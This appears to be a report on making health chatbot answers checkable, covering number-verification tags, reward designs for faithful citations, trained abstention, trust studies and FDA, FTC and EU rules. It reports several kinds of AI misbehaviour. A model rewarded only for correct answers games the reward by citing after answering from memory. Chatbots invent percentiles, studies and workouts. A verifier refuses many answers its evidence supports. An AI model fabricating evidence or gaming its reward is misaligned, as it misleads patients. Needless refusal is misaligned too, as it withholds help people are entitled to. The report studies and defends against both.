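The company that operates a chatbot can log every tool call, but users normally see only the answer. Outside researchers have little more information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents. They found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had a published safety evaluation of their own. The index covers general-purpose agents up to the end of 2025, so companies that sell health chatbots may disclose more or less.

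Signed receipts would help outsiders only if an auditor could check them without also being able to forge them. NabaOS doesn't allow this, because it uses the same secret key to create and verify signatures. Epistemic Guard signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Neither design stops a dishonest company from signing a false record, because the company holds the signing key.

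Having the log doesn't make an audit quick. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a long list of events doesn't show which ones matter for a particular conclusion. Their program arranges a session's records into a graph, so a reviewer can start from a claim and follow links back to the tool output. A language model groups the records and draws the links, so a reviewer should trust the copied records more than the connections between them.

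Users can still do part of the audit themselves. The man can check the 36 in his watch's app and the 132/84 on his monitor. If his phone's health app shows which device recorded each reading, he can also see when he changed watches. For the percentile, he can ask the chatbot which dataset it used and look up the row for his age. The chatbot's reply isn't evidence that it used that dataset, because a model can make up a source as easily as a percentile. But if the dataset is real, he can at least compare his own reading with it.

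## Building answers that can be checked

The man can check the answer only after reading it, and by then he may already believe that he is in the bottom 20%. Developers can act earlier by having the app compare each number with a stored record before displaying it. They can also train the model to cite only passages that support its claims, or to indicate that it has no evidence. Some of these designs correct the answer itself, while others add marks or links that help only if readers use them.

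### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A model can receive the right number from a tool and still write a different one. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposed a way to catch this when the app displays the answer. The tool returns each value as a record, and the model must wrap every number it takes from the tool in a tag with that record's ID. A program outside the model's control then compares the number with the record and chooses which mark the reader sees.

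Solatorio works at the World Bank and uses economic statistics as examples, but the record's seven fields also suit a health reading:

| Field | What it holds | Record for the man's VO2 max |
|---|---|---|
| Claim ID | The code that the model puts in the tag | c-0412 |
| Indicator | The quantity | VO2 max |
| Entity | The person or thing it describes | The man |
| Time | The date or period | 1 June 2026 |
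| Value | The number | 36 |
| Unit | The unit of measurement | ml/kg/min |
| Metadata | Other details, such as the version of a dataset | Estimate from his watch |

The developer or the data provider decides in advance how closely the displayed number has to match. Solatorio describes four rules. Suppose a record holds a daily average of 8,412.6 steps:

| Rule | A number passes if | Example that passes |
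|---|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the stored value | 8,412.6 |
| Rounded | both numbers agree after rounding to a set number of decimals | 8,413 |
| Alias | it equals the stored value after conversion from an approved scale | 8.4126 thousand |
| Tolerance | it is within a set margin and has a word such as "about" beside it | about 8,400, with a margin of 1% |

Solatorio suggests the exact rule for drug doses and looser rules for figures that people normally round. A rule that is too strict causes needless warnings. In one demonstration, the stored growth rate of the Philippine economy was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, which most readers would call correct, but under the exact rule the app put a warning beside it.

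The rounding rule can also be too loose, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. With rounding to whole numbers, an answer that gives an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.4% could pass when the recorded value is 5.7%, since both round to 6. Rounding only the stored value would fix this.

A number that passes gets a "verified" mark, with details of its source. A tagged number that fails gets a warning, and a number without a tag appears with no mark. The model can't mark a number as verified by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the app sets the status only from its own comparison.

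In the answer to "How is my heart?", the app would treat the numbers like this:

| Number in the answer | Matching record | What the man would see |
|---|---|---|
| VO2 max of 36 | Yes | Verified |
| Bottom 20% | No | No mark |
| Rise of 6 beats a minute | No, only the two averages | No mark |
| Blood pressure of 132/84 | Yes | Verified |
| 2024 study | No | No mark |

If the model tagged the 20 with the ID of the VO2 max record, the app would compare the 20 with the 36 in that record and show a warning. If the model made up an ID, the app would find no matching record, and the percentile would remain unverified.

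The rise of 6 is calculated correctly, but it looks the same as the invented percentile because Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work. Developers could handle these values by having the calculator return its result as a new record. This would also work for a percentile if the calculator had a suitable reference dataset.

The comparison checks only the number, not the words around it. If the model wrote that the man's resting heart rate was 64 a year ago and tagged the figure with the record from his new watch, the 64 would pass despite the wrong date. *NumTrace* found many errors of this kind. The man could notice the mistake by looking at the record's date.

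Like a log check, this check passes an accurate copy of a wrong figure, so the 36 would be verified even if the watch read too low. Solatorio acknowledges that a mark guarantees only agreement with the source, and that users may take it as approval of the whole answer. Readers could easily make this mistake with sentence (a) because the verified 36 and the unmarked 20% are a few words apart.

Solatorio proves mathematically that the program can't verify a number without a matching record, but gives no figures on how often models include the tags. If a model often omits them, correct readings appear without marks and the system looks unreliable. Solatorio also doesn't test how readers respond to the marks.

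### Rewarding claims that the evidence supports

Most health claims are not numbers that a program can look up, but developers can train the model to stay closer to its sources. In *MedAgent-R1*, researchers trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical exam questions. The model searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, writes a summary in which each claim cites a numbered search result, and then answers.

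The team first trained the model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times (eight here), a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When the team rewarded correct answers without checking the evidence, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. "Fabricated" here covers any claim that has no citation or whose cited passages do not support it, even if the documents are real. The model could earn the full reward by answering from memory and adding a citation afterwards, so the reward did little to encourage careful reading.

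The team's solution was to give no credit for a correct answer unless every claim in the summary had support:

score = correct × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches

- **Correct** is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Faithfulness** comes from a separate model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the cited passages support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, faithfulness is their average. Otherwise it is −0.5.
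- **Gate** is 1 if faithfulness is positive and 0 if it is not.
- **Relevance** is the share of searches that returned something relevant to the query.
- **Searches** is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. This discourages the model from collecting many documents in the hope that one will fit.

Suppose the model makes three attempts at a question, each with two relevant searches and three claims:

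| Attempt | Support for each claim | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | 0.90, 0.30, 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.08 |

A single unsupported claim therefore carries a larger penalty than a wrong answer. The strict threshold prevents the model from offsetting one invented claim with several good ones, as it could under a plain average.

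GPT-5.5 then judged the claims on 800 questions. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the team replaced the search results with documents retrieved for other questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Accuracy lost with the wrong documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 8.4 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 5.2 points |
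| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 16.6 points |

Two physicians also reviewed 300 cited claims, half from each of the two rewarded models. They judged 29.9% of the claims to be fabricated for the model rewarded for correct answers, and 5.2% for the model given the full reward. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, and it left out claims with no citation. These figures therefore confirm that the gap is large, but they aren't estimates of the exact rates.

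The physicians and GPT-5.5 disagreed mostly about small inferences, such as the earlier example of a drug dose for a patient with an eGFR of 72. The physicians were more lenient, so the automated count may be somewhat too high for claims of this kind.

In a sample case of a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, the fully trained model avoided the dispute by searching again and finding drug labelling that explicitly requires no dose change above an eGFR of 30. Both rewarded models correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin, so a test of final answers alone would have scored them equally. But the model rewarded for correct answers searched only once, then wrote from memory that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and the 38% was for deaths from cardiovascular disease. The fully trained model retrieved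 the trial and attached the 38% to the right outcome.

The test with the wrong documents is a form of the source-changing experiment for citation faithfulness. The fully trained model lost the most accuracy, which suggests that its answers depended on what it read. With the wrong documents, it answered 58.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.4% for the model rewarded for correct answers. The fully trained model's dependence on documents is a weakness when search fails, so a model trained this way also needs a way to recognise failed retrieval, such as the status line that Sethi and colleagues tested.

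The results come from exam questions and small models, though a 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with 30.5% of claims fabricated under the reward for correct answers and 4.3% under the full reward. GPT-4o, a much larger model, fabricated 8.8% of its claims with the same search tools and none of this training, so the strongest current models may have less to gain. The reward also can't penalize misleading emphasis or missing warnings, because it scores only the claims the model wrote.

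### Training a model to abstain

When the search results don't contain the answer, a model should abstain. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, trained a model to do this as part of a system that works in four steps:

1. The system searches medical abstracts, textbooks and other references.
2. A verifier model reads the results. It writes either a chain of reasoning with citations or a fixed statement that the evidence is insufficient, together with a list of what is missing.
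3. If the evidence is insufficient, the system adds the missing points to the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. A second model answers from the verifier's reasoning.

Training used more than 17,000 examples to teach the verifier to prefer good responses to bad ones. Good responses included abstentions when the documents were inadequate. Bad ones included reasoning that the documents did not support, citations to the wrong document, and refusals when the documents were good enough. Without that last group, the verifier could have learned that refusing is always safe.

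The trained verifier still refused too often. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, training reduced the rate of unnecessary refusals from 63.3% to 49.1%. The definition suggests that these are shares of the questions with adequate evidence, in which case the trained verifier still rejected about half of the answers it could have supported. Its reasoning was not especially reliable either. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the rate of reasoning that did not follow from the cited documents fell from 57.9% to 43.0%.

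Users would not see most of these refusals, because an unnecessary refusal first leads to another search. If all three rounds fail, the system answers from the model's training. This makes sense for a multiple-choice exam, where guesses aren't penalized. The system's average accuracy was 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. In a health chatbot, however, the fallback would give users an ungrounded answer when the verifier had found no evidence to support it. The abstention would protect users only if the chatbot passed on the verifier's statement, and then they would see the unnecessary refusals too.

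### How citations change trust

A faithful citation can't help readers judge an answer if they respond the same way to an unfaithful one. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine searches, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated how much they trusted them. Some participants saw answers with reference links, and others saw answers without them.

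Links increased people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Invalid or hallucinated links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education. Most of the nine searches were about public policy, and only the vaccine question asked for practical health information, so the effect could be larger or smaller for someone reading about their own health.

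Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT any question. Participants saw each answer with no citations, one citation or five, and rated their trust from 1 to 10. The links came either from a web search for pages relevant to the answer or from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

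In this experiment, random links raised trust less than relevant ones. The result may differ from Li and Aral's because people could see a citation's web address by pointing at it, and an address about football under an answer about the moon is an obvious mismatch. A chatbot's invented reference usually fits the topic, so readers would have more trouble noticing it.

These experiments varied the links but not the numbers in the text, so they can't show whether people believe "the bottom 20%" more readily than "below average". But a precise figure may well suggest that someone looked it up.

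### How often people open the sources

Ding and colleagues also recorded when participants used the mouse to check a citation. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation (9.8%). About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once, so a fair number were willing to check but rarely did.

Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. Checking may have revealed problems, or people may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two. Li and Aral, by contrast, found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so a click is weak evidence that someone is reading critically.

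Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students pointed at only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Even so, satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny and the questions covered general knowledge, such as why leaves change colour. People with a worrying test result might check more. But ordinary users aren't asked to evaluate accuracy, as these students were, so they might check less.

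Readers who want to check an answer may find no source to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews on health questions and could check only 50.6% of the statements, partly because many had no citation. Citations supported statements less well when questions were more complex.

If most readers never open a source, designs that correct an answer before showing it should protect more people than designs that only add a link. For example, an app built on Proof-Carrying Numbers could withhold a personal percentile with no record to support it, instead of showing it without a mark.

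### Quotations and warnings

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on text with evidence attached, notes that quotations let users see the supporting passage directly. Readers can then check an answer more easily, without opening the source, but this doesn't establish that their judgement improves. *Verifiable by Construction* also found that even an accurate quotation often supports only part of the sentence it accompanies.

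The closest test comes from *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface that splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer have no support and which findings it left out. Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail for one editing task and ordinary source citations for another. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they did not change significantly more of its text. Many liked the idea but found the screen cluttered, and they were working under time pressure. Patients might find such detail even harder to use than these professional researchers did.

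Few people check the sources, but citations can still help those who do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which verifiable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and supported their reliance on right ones.

Warnings are easier to add, and most chatbots already have one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard one-line warning with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group of 116 saw only the standard line. The other 384 first read a series of cards about specific risks, each with an example of a bad health answer. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations.

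| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Standard line | Detailed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The drop in trust was statistically significant, but the difference in confidence was not. Warnings about health lowered trust more than general warnings did. Explaining why models make such errors had no clear additional effect. The warnings also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but didn't change their preference for chatbots for emotional companionship.

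With the detailed warnings, participants who understood AI better felt more confident about when to use it, while those who were less fond of analytical thinking felt less confident. The experiment measured attitudes, not whether people could tell a good answer from a bad one. Each warning card stayed on screen for at least five seconds and prompted participants to respond, so a warning that users can close immediately would probably have less effect.

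In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, who read 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain, a rash and a child's fever, and judged their accuracy. Five of the replies were inaccurate. Depending on the scenario, between 11% and 36% of people agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate. The highest figure was for a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of a serious condition.

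Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The replies with and without disclaimers also differed in other ways, and every participant saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. The researchers decided which replies were accurate without a clinician's review.

Two studies outside health also suggest that short disclaimers do little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated their trust in AI advice at an average of 3.94 out of 5 and generally found it credible whichever disclaimer they saw. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a disclaimer did not significantly change trust in AI-generated information, but a message that discredited AI as a source beforehand lowered it.

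A warning can lower trust without improving judgement. If it makes someone doubt a correct reading of 182/110 as much as an invented percentile, it may delay care the person needs. Marking individual claims could in principle work better because it separates the correct claim from the invented one, but this still needs testing with patients.

### When caution makes answers less useful

Many users would object to a chatbot that keeps refusing to answer or fills its answers with warnings. They came for help, and some can't easily see a doctor. If the chatbot is too cautious, they may ignore its warnings or switch to a less careful product.

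Several experiments lend this some support. Ning and colleagues' verifier rejected a large share of the answers its documents could have supported. When the MedAgent-R1 team doubled the weight on faithfulness, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1% and the model began to hedge. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring the text by the model's confidence reduced trust even when some of the colour indicated high confidence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe earlier work in which highlighting uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance. These methods often took people more time, though, and didn't reliably help them decide when to rely on the model.

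None of these studies measured whether patients fared worse because a chatbot abstained. The fall in accuracy was also small, and the standard version of MedAgent-R1 was slightly more accurate than the version rewarded for correct answers. A model can therefore become more faithful, up to a point, without becoming less useful.

Much of the cost comes from refusing a whole question when only one claim lacks evidence. The chatbot could have left out just the unsupported parts of its answer to the man:

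"Your watch estimates your VO2 max at 36. I have no data on other men, so I can't rank it. Your resting heart rate averaged 58 on your old watch and 64 on your new one, but the watches may measure it differently. I can see only one blood pressure reading, 132/84. Could you take more over the next week? Do you have diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease?"

This version is longer than the original, but every reading in it has a record, and the man learns what to do next.

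## Scientific and legal standards for health claims

A developer can build a chatbot that leaves out unsupported claims, but might not do so unless someone requires it. Medicine, advertising law and medical device law already have standards for health claims. Most predate chatbots and apply to a particular group, such as guideline panels or device makers. It is often unclear whether they cover a chatbot's statement like "you are in the bottom 20% of men your age".

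### Certainty of evidence and strength of a recommendation

The World Health Organization and many medical societies rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A guideline panel that uses GRADE judges separately how certain the evidence is and how strongly to recommend acting on it.

Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. For a question about a treatment, randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have flawed methods, disagree with each other, include too few people, or examine different people or outcomes from the ones in question. It also lowers the rating if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational studies, for example when the effect is very large.

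Suppose a few small trials find that a supplement lowers blood pressure in people over 70, and a 45-year-old man asks about it. Under GRADE, the certainty of the evidence starts at high, drops one level because the trials are small and another because the participants were much older than he is, and ends at low. GRADE's suggested wording is then that the supplement "may" lower his blood pressure, since only high certainty would justify saying that it "lowers" it.

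A recommendation is either strong or conditional. The panel weighs benefits against harms and considers the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, and cost. If good trials show that a drug slightly lowers the risk of a heart attack but slightly raises the risk of bleeding, the panel might still make only a conditional recommendation, because people differ in which risk worries them more. It could also strongly recommend an antidote for a deadly poison based on a few case reports. The American blood pressure guideline uses its own scheme, which also grades strength and evidence separately.

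The answer to "How is my heart?" contains neither judgement. Sentence (c) leaves out the strength of the guideline's recommendation, and sentence (d) relies on one study, whereas a GRADE rating covers all the evidence on an outcome.

GRADE is voluntary. A chatbot with a guideline in its context could copy the panel's ratings into its answer, but GRADE does not require developers to make it do so. Models can also fail to preserve the ratings, as in the strength inflation that Zhang and colleagues counted.

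### What studies of health chatbots should report

CHART is a reporting standard for studies that test health chatbots. The CHART Collaborative first reviewed 137 studies that appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release (*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, 2025). Fewer than 40% reported basic details of how the researchers had questioned the chatbot, such as the date or number of prompts. Most gave too little information to identify the model.

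The group then had 531 people, including clinicians, AI researchers and patients, rate possible checklist items in two rounds. A panel of 48 settled on a final list of 12 items, divided into 39 subitems. Among other things, researchers should report the model's name, version and release date. An accompanying diagram has spaces for when, where and in what language they asked the questions, who wrote the prompts, and who judged the answers. It also has a space for repeated questions and the number of discrepancies between answers.

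A fabrication rate for "ChatGPT" means little without these details, because such rates vary widely with the model, the prompt and the use of search. Asking the same question repeatedly would also reveal unstable answers, like the heart grades in *The Washington Post*'s test.

CHART is a standard for how researchers report studies of chatbots. It does not cover the answers chatbots give patients, and a study can follow it completely while using questions that no patient would ask.

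### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and this can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that helps with medical decisions if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
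2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways, but of the standards discussed here, its advice on that condition comes closest to requiring that claims be grounded. The table applies some of that advice to the man's answer.

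| What the professional should be able to see | What the chatbot gave the man |
|---|---|
| Identifiable sources, such as a guideline with its date or version | A guideline with no edition, and a study it had not opened |
| How the software matched the patient's data to a guideline's criteria | Nothing |
| How it compared the patient with a reference database | A percentile with no database |
| Missing or unexpected data | No mention of the single blood pressure reading or the change of watch |

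The FDA also expects the medical information behind a recommendation to be independently verified, supported by evidence and free of material omissions, a standard that a fabricated study could not meet.

Advice to patients falls outside the exemption because the third and fourth conditions refer to a health care professional. The guidance states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A review is a safeguard only if the reviewer has the knowledge and time to find a mistake, and a patient at home may have the time but lack the training. The FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and it excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because even a doctor would be unlikely to have time to check it.

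A chatbot that showed the man every source would therefore still not qualify for the exemption. In theory, it would face stricter treatment, because devices can need FDA review before sale. But the agency has chosen not to enforce the rules for many low-risk products, and a company can argue that its general-purpose chatbot isn't intended for medical use. Commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's purview as of September 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. By then, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images.

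Software for doctors has to show its reasoning to stay exempt from device rules, but a chatbot for the public may face neither that requirement nor regulatory review.

### The policy on wellness products

Many health apps rely on a different policy. In *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, the FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. These products can track fitness or sleep, and can also link healthy habits to a lower risk of a disease, as long as the link is generally accepted and appears in peer-reviewed publications or official statements by medical organisations.

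The 2026 version adds conditions for products that estimate body measurements with sensors. These products can't prompt specific medical action, and they can't show values that resemble clinical ones unless testing or published research has validated those values.

The FDA's treatment of blood pressure features shows how much the boundary between wellness products and medical devices has moved. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to the fitness band maker WHOOP, alleging that its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature needed clearance. The letter pointed to the company's statements about daily estimates and "medical grade" insights, according to the National Law Review. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* reports that the FDA said in a further communication that September that blood pressure products did not fall under its wellness policy. Four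 months later, new guidance allowed some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that a wearable that tracks sleep, pulse and blood pressure can now qualify if its blood pressure values are validated and its maker doesn't imply a medical use.

The policy would treat the man's four sentences differently. Wellness products can show trends and ranges and relate them to activity, so a fitness ranking or a change in resting heart rate could fit the policy. His VO2 max of 36 might need validation, because doctors use the same measure. However, the policy's conditions do not mention reference datasets or changes of device, so an app could meet them with a validated 36 and an invented percentile. Sentence (c) would probably take the app outside the policy because it gives treatment guidance. Sentence (d) might too, if "risk" refers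 to a specific disease.

A wellness app can suggest that a user see a professional when a value is outside its usual range. But the message can't name a disease, call the value abnormal or include a clinical threshold. The app could tell the man that a check-up may be helpful, but not that his blood pressure is above the guideline's 130/80. The rule limits medical advice from unreviewed products, which seems sensible, but it also encourages vague messages that a reader can't check.

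The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI products. The guidance covers labels, advertising and interfaces, which a company can review before release. A chatbot, however, can produce a diagnostic threshold in one conversation and not in the next.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

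The paper proposes ranking software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026) describes four levels of independence in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Software can give information without directing anyone, direct an action, act under a professional's supervision, or act entirely on its own. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for future heart risk with an instruction to go to an emergency department. On this scale, sentence (c) directs an action, while "the bottom 20%" only informs. An invented percentile could therefore rank as low risk, because the scale measures the consequences of an error, not the likelihood that data support the claim.

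Testing would have two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first run the finished product on standard test questions, then confirm the results with real patient data, actors playing patients, or clinicians reviewing the answers. Lenz objects that the paper does not cover how developers should first define an acceptable output when the software can answer the same question in many ways. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

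Products for patients may need stricter controls than products for clinicians, because people without medical training are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The findings that people rarely open citations support this.

The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal policy could be months or years away. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance came years later.

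More than 500 comments had arrived by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part ranking but asks the FDA not to use "device" for software outside the legal definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Health care provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

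### Advertising law and the evidence behind a claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, whether or not a product is a medical device. Under its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), a company needs "competent and reliable scientific evidence" before making a health claim. Such evidence is research that experts in the field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials in people for claims about health benefits.

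The rule is stricter when an advertiser describes its evidence. A company that claims "studies show" a benefit must have studies that show it. An advertiser that used sentence (d) to sell a heart supplement would clearly violate this rule if the study didn't exist or didn't support the claim.

It remains an open question whether the same sentence in a chatbot's answer is a health claim by the company. One argument that it is one is that the law covers deceptive practices in general, not just advertisements. The company also designs the chatbot, sells access to it and profits when people trust its answers. A user who reads "a 2024 study shows" may be misled in the same way as someone reading an advertisement.

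However, the evidence rule assumes that a company knows what it will claim and can collect the evidence first. Nobody at the company reviews a generated sentence before the user reads it. "The bottom 20%" also doesn't promote a product, so it resembles a statement in a health book, which has strong free speech protection in the United States. The rule would be easier to apply if the chatbot recommended a supplement whose maker had paid for the recommendation.

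The FTC's past cases mostly concern what companies promised about their products. In 2016, it settled with Aura Labs, which had claimed that its smartphone app measured blood pressure as accurately as a cuff. In 2024, it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a lawyer's. A company that advertised its health chatbot's answers as "evidence-based" would risk a similar case if many of their references were invented. Such a case seems more likely than one about a single generated sentence.

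CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the inquiry may never examine the evidence behind health answers.

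### European rules

In the European Union, whether software is a medical device also depends on the manufacturer's intention. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease in individual people, but not software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing. The label, instructions and promotional material establish the manufacturer's intention.

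The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that doctors can check. In Snitem (2017), decided under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that software which compares a patient's data with drug information to find dangerous prescriptions can be a medical device, even though a doctor makes the final decision.

Under the current regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The man's chatbot would almost certainly need this assessment if a company marketed it as a way to decide whether to start blood pressure medication, but the company could argue that no assessment was necessary if it marketed the chatbot as a general assistant. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation,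 including to how it classifies software.

The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess the device. The system's provider must then manage risks, use suitable data, declare the system's accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also record events automatically. Depending on what they cover, these records could include much of the tool log an auditor needs to check an answer, although the Act doesn't give patients a general right to see them.

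The original text applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay until 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the amended text before relying on either date. The main duty for a chatbot that is not a device is much lighter. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. From this disclosure, the man would know that software had written his answer, but not whether any data supported the percentile.

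### What developers require of themselves

Google has published the most detailed of the developers' own standards discussed here. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe five principles called SHARP: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Each principle breaks down into things that human raters or an LLM judge can assess. Four of them concern the failures in this report's subject directly:

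| Criterion | What raters assess |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Whether the system calculates and presents its results accurately |
| Hallucinations | Whether the answer contains invented information |
| Consensus | Whether it agrees with scientific and clinical opinion |
| Grounding | Whether its claims can be traced to a knowledge base |

The team applied the framework to Insights explorer, an experimental Fitbit chatbot that more than 13,000 people agreed to try. The test questions included "When was the last time I ran for more than 1 mile?" When the data are missing, a later version explains why it can't answer instead of giving a standard refusal. This form of abstention is useful and would have helped the Google Health Coach users who complained of invented workouts.

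SHARP is an evaluation method, and each development team sets its own targets, so a product can go through the whole process and still report a run that never happened. The consensus criterion also can't detect every ungrounded claim, because an answer may agree with medical opinion about fitness in general and still give the wrong percentile for one man.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by 262 doctors for what a good next reply would include or avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge marks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

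For example, the criteria for one conversation might give 8 points for requesting more blood pressure readings, 6 for explaining what VO2 max is, and −7 for recommending medication on the basis of one reading. A reply that requests more readings but recommends medication anyway would score (8 − 7) ÷ 14, or about 7%. An invented percentile would lower the score only if a doctor had written a criterion against it. Even then, the judge could not distinguish a calculated percentile from a plausible guess, because it reads the conversation without a tool log.

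OpenAI's usage policies, as updated in October 2025, prohibit people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Under its terms of use, users also should not rely on the output as their only source of truth. These rules make users responsible for checking the output. They don't require the model to have a dataset before it gives a percentile, or to open a study before citing it.

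### Information or diagnosis?

Companies generally describe their health chatbots as sources of information, not diagnosis. Winslow and colleagues write that Insights explorer was for informational purposes and not intended to diagnose or treat any disease. OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar replies after *The Washington Post*'s test.

This position has some merit. Books, newspapers and hospital websites explain symptoms and treatments without a regulator's approval, and people benefit from that freedom. Someone who can't easily see a doctor may learn from a chatbot that a symptom is urgent. The Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

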